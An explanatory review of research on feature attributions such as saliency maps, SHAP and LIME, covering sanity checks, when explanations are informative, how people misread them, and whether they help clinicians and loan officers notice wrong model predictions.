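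This shows that guided backpropagation doesn't entirely ignore the model. But the method still isn't safe for ordinary photographs, because a user couldn't tell a trained network's map from a random network's. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* relies mostly on inspecting example maps, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to random weights.

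Yona and Greenfeld's other criticism, that the test is too easy to pass, has held up better. Researchers still use the test to evaluate new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low correlation between maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. But a program that generated random maps, using the network's weights as the seed, would also pass. The test can detect a map that doesn't depend on the model, but passing it doesn't show that a map describes the model correctly.

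### What "informative" means

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, set a higher bar than dependence on the model. They ask whether an explanation rules out any behaviour that the prediction alone leaves open. The recipient starts with a class of functions $\mathcal F$ that the model might belong to, for example all decision trees. After seeing the prediction for a case $x_0$, and then the explanation $E$, the recipient is left with

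$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: E(g,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}$$

We then draw a random sample of other cases and list every combination of predictions that the functions in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that the second list is shorter than the first. If the lists are always the same, the explanation is uninformative, because it rules out no combination of predictions for other cases.

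If the applicant knows that the lender's original formula is linear, they can work out all of it from the score and the gradient. But if the formula may also contain tiny waves, the gradient could be almost anything. Adding a wave such as 0.001 × sin(1000 × age) changes no score by more than 0.001, but it can move the gradient for age from 0.04 to anywhere between −0.96 and 1.04, depending on where the wave starts.

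The results for the main types of explanation follow this pattern. The last two rows cover counterfactuals, which are different cases that get the opposite decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with limits on the gradient and on how fast it changes; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
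| Marginal SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | None of the classes tested | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The second SHAP entry is the most surprising because SHAP seems so well suited to these models. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, SHAP gives exactly what each feature contributes compared with its average contribution. But if each function can be arbitrarily jagged, the contribution of an income of 40,000 guarantees nothing about the contribution of an income of 41,000.

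Collecting more explanations doesn't help in the uninformative cases, as long as the number is finite. A deep enough tree can be consistent with all of them and still give arbitrary scores to any other sample of people.

The proofs assume tabular data, exact calculations and features that vary continuously, so that two people practically never share a value. Ages in whole years don't fit this last assumption. Because SHAP uses the model's outputs for people who share a value with the applicant, the result may be too pessimistic for such data. Under the definition, an explanation is also uninformative if it makes one behaviour much more likely than another without excluding either. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future work. They regard explanations as a reasonable aid for exploring data or debugging code, but a problem in high-risk uses where recipients expect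 reliable conclusions.

### When an attribution does support a conclusion

"Informative" is also a weak standard, because an attribution meets it by ruling out a single behaviour in a tiny neighbourhood. Any real tree has limited depth, so its SHAP values may be informative in this sense and still be useless to the applicant.

For gradients, one can calculate how far the information reaches. If a feature's gradient is $g>0$ and can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of that feature, the output must keep rising for a distance of at least

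$$\frac{g}{\beta}$$

If the gradient of 0.04 per year of age can change by at most 0.002 with each year, the score is certain to rise for at least the next 20 years, but if it can change by 0.04, the rise is certain for only one year. Training methods that reduce a model's curvature, which keep saliency maps steady under small changes to the image, should therefore also make each gradient valid over a longer range. However, the recipient has to know the limit on how fast the gradient can change, and ordinary explanations don't include it.

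The nearest counterfactual needs no such limit because it describes a whole region. If the closest accepted case to a refused applicant differs only in having an income of 45,000, then every case closer to the applicant is also refused. Günther and colleagues note that practical software searches for a close case without guaranteeing that it is the closest, so an even closer case might be accepted.

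*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions to single features can't model certain extremely simple functions that have only one group of correlated features. Its positive result is for attributions to groups of features.

### Querying the model directly

The lender can answer the applicant's question at the start without an attribution, by running the model again with an income of 5 and seeing whether the score goes up. This takes one extra prediction and gives the right answer for all four models. Kernel SHAP already runs the model on many altered cases, but it averages the results, which answers a different question.

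A question about a range of values takes more runs. Say an auditor wants to know whether increasing a feature by up to $\delta$ ever raises the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output can change by at most $L$ per unit. Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying $n$ random values in the range and answering yes if any of them raises the output. This never gives a false alarm when no increase raises the output, and it detects a real effect with a probability of

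$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The fraction is the smallest share of the range that a bump of height $\varepsilon$ can cover, unless the edge of the range cuts the bump off. With $L=1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of $\varepsilon=0.01$, this share is 0.4, so five runs have a 92% chance of detecting the effect.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, because the random values must land in the bump for every feature. With ten features, only $0.4^{10}$ of runs do so, or about one in 10,000, and it takes about 22,000 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting the bump. With 20 features, it would take about 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no other way of choosing the queries does much better in the worst case, although a search that exploits a particular model's structure might.

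Direct queries also require someone to specify the question in advance, so they are a poor way to discover that a newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting". An attribution can suggest that word, and deleting it from a few hundred messages can then test whether the classifier relies on it. The altered cases can be unrealistic, as they can with SHAP. The person who most wants the answer often can't run the model. A refused applicant has to rely on the lender to run it, but can at least ask a question with a definite answer, such as "Would you have approved me if I earned 45,000?"

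## What non-specialists read into an attribution

An applicant who can't put such a question to the lender has only the attribution (age −0.6, income −0.2). They may not understand the chart itself, such as what the minus sign beside age means. They may read it correctly but draw a conclusion it doesn't support, such as that a raise wouldn't help. They may also feel sure they understand it when they don't.

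Each problem needs its own kind of test. Researchers can check whether people can read a chart by asking questions that can be answered from it, and whether they read too much into it by adding questions that can't, with "cannot tell" as an option. Many studies only ask people to rate a chart's clarity, which measures just how well they think they understand it.

### Four conclusions the numbers don't support

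A common mistake is to treat a negative attribution as advice to increase the feature. This happens to work for the lender's applicant, because the formula rewards both age and income. But suppose the lender also subtracted 0.1 points for every existing loan. If the average is two loans, an applicant with five would get an attribution of −0.3 for loans, and a sixth loan would lower their score further.

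People also assume that the feature with the largest score is the best one to change. If the lender refuses everyone below 4.5, the applicant needs another 0.5 points. Age has three times the attribution of income, but the applicant would have to wait twelve and a half years to gain those points from age alone. A raise of 25,000 would add them immediately.

Non-specialists can just as easily mistake one person's scores for a description of the whole model. The applicant might tell a friend that this lender bases its decisions mainly on age. But if the friend is 45 and earns 20,000, their attribution would be 0 for age and −0.6 for income.

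The fourth mistake is to treat a contribution to the score as a cause in the world. The −0.6 describes the lender's formula and is not evidence that being young makes people miss payments. Older applicants may have repaid more reliably because they had already paid off their homes. The model could have learned the same coefficient for age whether the cause was age itself or a paid-off home.

### Can people read the chart?

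Some evidence suggests that attribution charts are easy to read. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. They showed them cards with 12 kinds of explanation for tasks such as estimating a house price or diabetes risk. In their summary, they describe feature attributions as "simple and easy to understand" and counterfactual examples as hard to understand. They also warn that attributions can create an "illusion of causality" and recommend alerting users to this.

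However, the researchers chose types of explanation that they thought required no technical knowledge. They also explained the cards to each participant and answered questions before asking which cards were useful. The study suggests that most people can follow an attribution chart when someone is there to explain it, but people who receive a refusal letter rarely have that help.

Legal experts were less comfortable with SHAP charts. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in European data protection law to act as a bank's legal adviser and assess explanations for a refused loan. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. All nine saw a global SHAP chart, which averages the scores over many applicants, and eight also saw SHAP charts for the refused applicant.

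The experts generally found the global chart unhelpful and too difficult for an average customer. Their opinions on the individual charts ranged from "somewhat useful" to "uninformative" and "too difficult for me", and some asked for plain text instead. These are opinions about clarity, and nobody tested what the experts had understood. One expert suspected that the global chart was misleading because moving money from savings to a checking account wouldn't improve anyone's chances of getting credit. That is probably true, but the expert seems to have misread the chart as advice to move money, when it only showed average importance.

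Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues measured comprehension in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), though not among laypeople. All 46 participants had experience in machine learning or data science, but 34 had never used tools such as LIME. The researchers gave LIME explanations to 24 people and SHAP explanations to 22, for a model that sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. They hid the feature names because people in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about things like crime rates instead of reading the charts.

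After studying three homes with explanations, participants answered questions about two similar homes, such as which features mattered most and whether a feature's value made a low price more likely. They gained points for correct answers and lost points for wrong ones. SHAP users averaged 13.7 points in total and LIME users 11.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. SHAP users did much worse on the home for which the model was less certain, averaging 5.6 points compared with 8.2 on the other.

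Some of their difficulties came from the scale of the SHAP charts, which adjusted to each case, so even tiny contributions could get long bars. On such a chart, an applicant with scores of −0.06 and −0.02 would see the same picture as the lender's applicant, whose scores are ten times as large. Jalali and colleagues recommend a fixed scale, which would be easy to introduce.

### Filling in what is missing

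People still make many mistakes even when they can read the chart. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied these mistakes first in interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. The researchers trained a neural network on credit data and presented it as a system for deciding who gets a higher credit limit. It scored applicants from 0 to 100 using six features, such as the share of payments made on time. A fictional applicant, Alex, scored 31.

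Participants saw three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time. The first was a SHAP chart. The second was a counterfactual, the smallest set of changes that would give Alex a different result. The third was a set of curves showing how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

The researchers asked the same four questions about each explanation and told participants to use only what they were shown. No explanation could answer all four. The table shows how many of the nine participants derived an answer when the explanation couldn't support one.

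| Question | SHAP chart | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features mattered most? | Answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature's current value help or hurt? | Answerable | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise the score? | 4 | 1 | Answerable |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | Answerable | Answerable |

All nine participants read the SHAP chart correctly for the two questions that could be answered from it, which supports the view that people can follow such charts. But five also used it to answer at least one question that couldn't be. One participant noted that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". This is the same mistake as taking a negative score for existing loans as advice to borrow more.

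The curves misled people even more. All nine participants judged a feature's importance by the slope or shape of its curve. This fails for the lender's formula, where the line for income has the same slope for everyone, but a person with an average income gets an attribution of 0 for it. All nine also assumed that Alex's curves would apply to other applicants.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term borrowed from software engineering. A leaky explanation is simplified by leaving out details that readers need to know what they can conclude. When readers want an answer that the explanation doesn't contain, they make an assumption about how it works and reason from there. A SHAP chart is enough for someone who only wants to know which features contributed most to Alex's score, but it becomes leaky when the same person asks what Alex should do next, because the answer depends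 on the shape of the model, which the chart doesn't show.

In this account, the reader and the explanation are both partly at fault. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, also warn against looking for a single cause. They separate technical failures, such as an unfaithful explanation, from misinterpretations, which can occur even when the prediction is accurate and the explanation faithful. But some failures involve both. For example, people may misunderstand an explanation because nobody told them how the method handles correlated features.

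With nine participants, the counts in the table are only a rough guide to how common each mistake is. Participants also don't seem to have supplied missing information every time, since fewer than half did so for either of the questions that the SHAP chart couldn't answer.

### More explanations didn't correct the mistakes

To fill the gaps in each explanation, the researchers showed participants all three together, which between them could answer all four questions. Most people stuck with whichever explanation they found most intuitive. One participant had used the curves to rank the features, then found a similar ranking in the SHAP chart and took the agreement as proof that the curves were a good way to rank features, although it could have been a coincidence. Another couldn't make sense of the increases and decreases in the SHAP chart, so they ignored it and kept using the curves.

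Next, participants could question a chatbot, which replied with whichever explanation suited the question. This didn't reliably help either. One participant was looking at Alex's SHAP chart when the chatbot showed a ranking of features for the whole model. The participant found the difference between the two rankings "very confusing" because the chatbot didn't explain why one person's ranking can differ from the overall one. Another read about feature importance but still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the most important ones.

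The missing information had been there both times, but nobody had told participants that their earlier reasoning was wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes only from these interviews. Participants had also just explained their answers aloud to a researcher, which may have made them more reluctant to change their minds.

### Telling people what they can't conclude

The researchers then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, to correct the reasoning itself. It uses a written description of each method's purpose, how the method works and which conclusions it doesn't support, including those people mistakenly drew in the interviews. A language model compares the user's question with this description. If the current explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why and shows one that can. Ordinary software calculates the explanations, so the language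 model doesn't have to invent any numbers. The approach follows research on teaching, which has found that people give up a misconception more readily when a text names it, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative.

Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people, most of whom said they knew little about AI. Each person saw either SHAP charts or curves, in one of three versions. The first version included a short note on what the explanation showed. The second added a chatbot that told users when their question went beyond the explanation, and why. The third used the full Explanation Navigator, which did the same and then supplied a suitable explanation. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

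Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Version | SHAP chart, answerable questions | SHAP chart, unanswerable questions | Curves, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
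| Explanation with a short note | 68% | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 79% | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that states the limits and supplies another explanation | 80% | 66% | 61% |

Someone picking answers at random would have chosen "cannot tell" about 28% of the time, so the 29% means that people who had only the SHAP chart and a short note were no better than chance at recognising what they couldn't learn from the chart. With curves they did worse, probably because a steep curve looks like a sign of importance.

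Stating the limits improved the SHAP result by 21 percentage points, and adding another explanation raised it by 16 more. People also did better on the questions that the chart could answer, so they weren't simply choosing "cannot tell" more often. The paper's figures for all ten SHAP questions (49%, 62% and 76%) don't quite match the separate results, which imply 44%, 62% and 72%, but the total improvement is about 27 points either way.

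Several things probably helped the chatbots. People who used them spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. They also got a lot of practice, since the researchers estimated that the explanation they were shown couldn't answer 78% of their questions. The test followed immediately, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts. The online study also didn't include a chatbot that supplied other explanations without stating any limits, so it can't confirm the interview finding that extra explanations alone don't help.

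Even with the full Explanation Navigator, people wrongly answered about a third of the questions that can't be answered from the SHAP chart. A lender can't assume that customers know the limits of an explanation just because they have discussed it.

### Feeling that one understands

Participants' ratings barely reflected these differences. In the online study, people who used the Explanation Navigator didn't rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand than people who had only the short note did, although they recognised far more of the unanswerable questions. People who saw SHAP charts with the chatbot that only stated limits rated the chart as less detailed than people who had no chatbot did. Both groups saw the same chart, so the first had presumably noticed how much it left out. A lender that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction might conclude that stating the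 limits had made the explanations worse.

The experienced participants in the comparison of LIME and SHAP also misjudged how well they were doing. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 of them which of the first two homes had been harder. Fifteen chose the first and felt that they had got used to the charts by the second, but none of them had answered the questions about the second home correctly. Confidence matched scores reasonably well among SHAP users, but not among LIME users.

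Bove and colleagues describe a known bias in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Psychologists call it the illusion of explanatory depth. A tidy chart with a few bars may well encourage it, because nothing on the chart looks difficult.

### Putting the numbers into words

Many people say they would prefer written explanations to bar charts, and language models can now write one for every case. In *Mind the XAI Gap*, Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) compared text written by a language model with LIME charts. Both explained why a model had used someone's fitness-tracker data to place them in a group with positive or negative well-being. The 56 participants rated the explanations from −3 to 3 on scales such as confusing to clear.

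| Comparison | LIME chart, clarity | Text, clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Different people rated each version (25 and 31 people) | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| The same 56 people rated both, side by side | −0.30 | 1.05 |

The first difference could be due to chance, but the second was statistically significant. People preferred the text once they could compare it with the chart. But 39 of the 56 participants came from science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and nobody tested what they understood.

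*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) tested explanations of a model that predicted liver disease from blood tests on five laypeople and two doctors. Participants rated their understanding of each of three versions from 1 to 5. The laypeople gave an average of 1.6 to SHAP charts alone, 2.6 to charts with a general explanation by ChatGPT, and 3.3 to charts with text tailored to the medical context and the reader's background. The doctors' ratings rose only from 3.3 to 4.2, and they asked for shorter text. With so few participants, these averages are weak evidence, but the laypeople's low rating for charts alone is still a good reason not to send people a chart without text.

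Text can add the same unsupported conclusions that people draw on their own. In one of the fitness examples, the language model wrote that someone had not been very active, "which may be contributing to their negative well-being". The model being explained had only used low activity to assign the person to a group, and LIME can't show that walking more would make anyone feel better. In the liver example, ChatGPT wrote that a patient's high level of one enzyme could indicate liver problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The SHAP value contained no information about alcohol, but a patient could easily think that the model had detected heavy drinking.

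Neither statement is absurd as general knowledge, which makes the mistake harder to notice. A language model can also get the explanation wrong. While developing their software, Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes confused a patient's predicted risk with the average for all patients, so they added definitions to its instructions. In the fitness study, two language models estimated the importance of each feature themselves. With several worked examples in its instructions, the better model ranked features almost as LIME did, with an average correlation of 0.92 over 20 cases. Without examples, its ranking was practically unrelated to LIME's, with a correlation of 0.01.

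Better ratings for text are therefore not enough to recommend it. Readers may prefer text partly because it is longer, since Bove and colleagues cite research in which people found longer explanations more plausible than shorter ones. A convincing test would involve asking readers of the text the same unanswerable questions as readers of the chart, which neither study did.

### Data scientists misread them too

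Training in machine learning doesn't solve the problem. Xuan and colleagues report that data scientists often misused interpretability tools (Kaur et al., 2020) and that data scientists' expectations of feature attributions didn't always match the methods' assumptions (Collaris et al., 2022).

In the comparison of LIME and SHAP, participants with more experience scored higher than those with less when using SHAP, but lower when using LIME. The experienced LIME users often answered more quickly, and people who took longer tended to score higher. Perhaps the experienced users trusted their first impression of a chart that looked familiar.

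Participants also tried to predict which of three price classes the model would choose for two new homes, after seeing one explained example from each class. They were right in 15 of 44 answers with SHAP and 20 of 48 with LIME, not much better than the third expected from guessing. The task was hard because the model had misclassified both homes, so participants who judged a home's class correctly would still mispredict the model's choice. The totals rose to 23 and 31 after participants saw more explained cases, including some the model had misclassified. But the questions and homes were the same as before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

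LIME's charts gave a range for each feature, and participants couldn't see why one low-priced home had a value "between 0.26 and 0.36" while another had one "below 0.26". Jalali and colleagues told a participant that the ranges depended on how the features interacted, but they may have misunderstood the ranges too. If they used LIME's default binning, each range covered a quarter of the data. The chart doesn't show how the ranges are set, and knowing statistics wouldn't help anyone guess.

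### Writing the limits into a letter

Most refused applicants will get a letter rather than a chatbot, but none of these studies tested a fixed statement of what an explanation can't show. The short note in the online study covered only what the explanation did show, and readers of the SHAP chart who were given it still performed at chance. Xuan and colleagues advise against listing every limit in advance, because readers would have to work out which ones mattered to them.

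A letter could still cover the question that people are most likely to ask. Among the questions that went beyond the SHAP chart, the most common concerned what the applicant could do to change the result. After comparing the applicant with the average, the lender could deal with this question in the same order as the Explanation Navigator, stating the limit first, then the reason and then the answer:

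"The comparison with our past applicants only shows how you differ from the average, not how to raise your score. We therefore ran your application again with a higher income of 65,000. With no other changes, you would have reached the 4.5 points we require."

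## Whether attributions help people notice a wrong prediction

A refused loan applicant reads an explanation after the decision, but a loan officer reviewing an application or a doctor reviewing a scan often reads one beforehand and can still overrule the model. The hope is that the explanation will help them recognize when they should.

Researchers use several measures to test whether attributions help people notice a wrong prediction. Some record how accurate people are when they work with the model, or whether people can predict its output. People who can predict an output may still not know whether it is correct, so this ability doesn't guarantee that they will catch a mistake. Other researchers count how many of the model's errors people detect, or measure appropriate reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

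Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with a model that is right about 80 of them. These invented figures show what might happen when the lender adds attributions:

| | Advice only | Advice with attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's trust in the model (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Right advice followed | 64 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |

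With attributions, the officer misses 14 of the model's errors instead of 8. A questionnaire about trust would still make the attributions look like a success, and overall accuracy would suggest that they had no effect. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 80 correct decisions, which is more than the officer makes with or without attributions.

If the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, and people follow a share $a$ of its right advice and correct a share $r$ of its wrong advice, their accuracy is

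$$p\,a+(1-p)\,r$$

If a model is right 98% of the time, $r$ matters in only 2% of cases, so a study that reports only overall accuracy could easily miss a large change in $r$. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026), a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the model's output and the final decision, then counting harmful and helpful changes separately.

 

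Many user studies use only questionnaires. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 evaluations with users, of which 33 covered SHAP and 30 LIME. Many of these evaluations asked people to rate their own understanding, trust or satisfaction.

### Two early experiments

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising animals. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breed the model gave for each, and a saliency map. They rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model was sound and the others had faults, such as having learned from wrong labels or relying on the background instead of the dog. These are some of the median ratings:

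| Model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Testers firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Most said that its maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it, and with Integrated Gradients it got the same median rating as the sound model. A separate computer test with birds and dogs confirmed that such maps do highlight the background, so the problem wasn't in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might depend less on the labels in a task where they have no prior knowledge.

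*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians against a biased model. The researchers gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

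One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps openly highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| Model | Advice only | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
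| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial doesn't rule out some protection. But even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done better without the model.

### What later medical studies found

Most newer evidence points the same way. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of them with attributions. The studies differed too much for a meta-analysis, so the reviewers counted the direction of the results:

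| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the 23 positive results for decisions count the benefit of the prediction as a benefit of the explanation. In one trial, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The review counts this as a positive result, although the maps added only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. When the maps prompted surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

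Two other trials that the reviewers rated at low risk of bias were no more favourable. Among 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy compared with the simplest version of the tool. In an emergency department, 45 doctors used Grad-CAM heatmaps with real patients during the COVID-19 pandemic and didn't change their diagnoses. Only eight of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias, and the median study involved ten clinicians.

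In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Ud Din and colleagues report that across 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. People designed the explanations by hand, so a faulty attribution method can't account for the result, and better heatmaps might not have helped.

An explanation can also raise overall accuracy without helping people notice errors. RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions* describes a 2024 experiment with chest X-rays that compared local explanations, which concern the image at hand, with more general ones. When the AI's advice was right, doctors were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% with general ones. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% accurate with local explanations and 26.1% with general ones, a difference that may be due to chance.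 Doctors accepted advice faster with local explanations, whether it was right or wrong.

### A trial that found the opposite

In a 2026 trial led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, heatmaps roughly halved how often radiologists followed altered advice from a model, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with the model's advice, and finally with Grad-CAM heatmaps as well. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the model's recommendations by one category. When the advice came before their own decision, radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When it came after a correct first reading, they changed to the wrong answer 33.9% of the time without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

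This is the best evidence that heatmaps can expose errors, but the design allows other explanations. The heatmaps always came last, so the radiologists may have become more sceptical of the model by then, or remembered some cases despite gaps of at least a month. The researchers also altered the advice rather than the model. If the heatmaps still reflected the model's original output, they may have conflicted with the altered advice in a way they wouldn't with a real error.

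*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) has a similar problem. Three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM, but they had already read every scan once without it, so a second look alone might have helped.

### The same questions with students

Experiments outside medicine can more cleanly separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students visual puzzles in which they had to choose the missing picture. Students answered alone, then saw the model's answer, then saw either a heatmap or an explanation written by a language model. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale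 from 1 to 5, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

In a second experiment, 100 students worked alone or with one of four kinds of support from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those with support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Students shown heatmaps, written explanations or the model's probabilities did not score significantly better than those shown only its answer.

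Written explanations did help 80 other students with questions from a law-school admission test. With the explanations, students answered 72.5% of questions correctly and corrected 47.5% of the model's errors, compared with 48.5% and 27.5% with the model's answer alone. Unlike feature attributions, these explanations set out an argument that students could check against the question line by line. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations made people rely on the model more, largely when it was wrong, and didn't meaningfully change accuracy.

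All of Cohen and colleagues' participants were science and engineering students, and the researchers picked hard questions, of which the model got four in ten wrong. A loan officer who sees a model fail once a week may behave quite differently.

### Why the effects are weak

Advice is very persuasive even without an explanation, and an attribution has to overcome this to help people notice a wrong prediction. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

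An attribution often gives the reader no way to tell that a prediction is wrong. The lender's applicant gets −0.6 for age and −0.2 for income whether or not they would repay the loan. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) notes that the main contributing features may be the same for right and wrong predictions. Similarly, a heatmap can highlight the right spot on a scan even when the model misclassifies what is there.

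If the model overlooks a tumour, the attribution map may not point to it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when a model wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. They also spent less time looking at the cancers, and a map that highlights something else would be unlikely to draw their attention back.

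Another proposed reason is that people take a plausible highlight as proof. The students' rising confidence fits this. So does a small study in Ud Din and colleagues' review, where explanations based on visual attributes and typical examples made six clinicians more confident in both right and wrong predictions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text. When the picture and the text disagreed, people were more likely to question the model.

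People may also ignore the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe. Adebayo and colleagues' testers likewise judged most models by their predicted labels. Reliance on wrong advice should stay the same if people ignore explanations and rise if they take them as proof. The studies include examples of both outcomes, so people probably miss wrong predictions for more than one reason.

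### Checking the model against one's own beliefs

Someone without expert knowledge can still compare an explanation with what they already believe. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, showed 15 people, most of them with a technical education, a tool that estimates the risk of type 2 diabetes. A bar-like chart showed the factors behind a sample patient's risk, and people could change the patient's age, weight and smoking status.

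Participants trusted the tool less when its results contradicted their expectations. One, who saw the risk go up as weight went down, would have trusted the tool more if it had behaved as expected. Another lost confidence because smoking had no effect. Some said they would look up the surprising results elsewhere.

The study didn't test whether people were detecting errors when they doubted surprising results, and nobody established which of those results were wrong. The doubts about weight may well have been justified, because the tool changed weight while holding related values such as cholesterol fixed, which can create patients unlike any in the training data. But people who judge a result by whether it surprises them would also reject some correct results and accept some wrong ones.

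### Where attributions helped

Attributions have most clearly helped when people could judge the highlighted evidence without relying on the model, so that a mistake could show up as a highlight in the wrong place. The engineer who saw that a newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting" knew that the word has nothing to do with religion. Testers who saw a highlighted background knew that it wasn't part of the dog, and they rated the model lower with two of the three methods. A breast radiologist can examine the highlighted tissue and decide whether it looks suspicious.

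The biased pneumonia model met both conditions, and the heatmaps still gave little protection. Clinicians know that pneumonia is in the lungs, not the bones, but they also had to realise, while diagnosing a patient, that the highlighted bones meant the model was using age. The engineer and the testers were looking for faults in a model, which makes an odd highlight much harder to dismiss.

An attribution that displays the applicant's data could help a loan officer in a similar way. If a 50-year-old is sitting across the desk and the chart shows "age 30: −0.6", the mistake is obvious. A plain list of the data would reveal it too, so an experiment would need a comparison group that sees only the list to test whether the attribution itself helps. The attribution's advantage over the list might be that it shows the officer which entries to check first.

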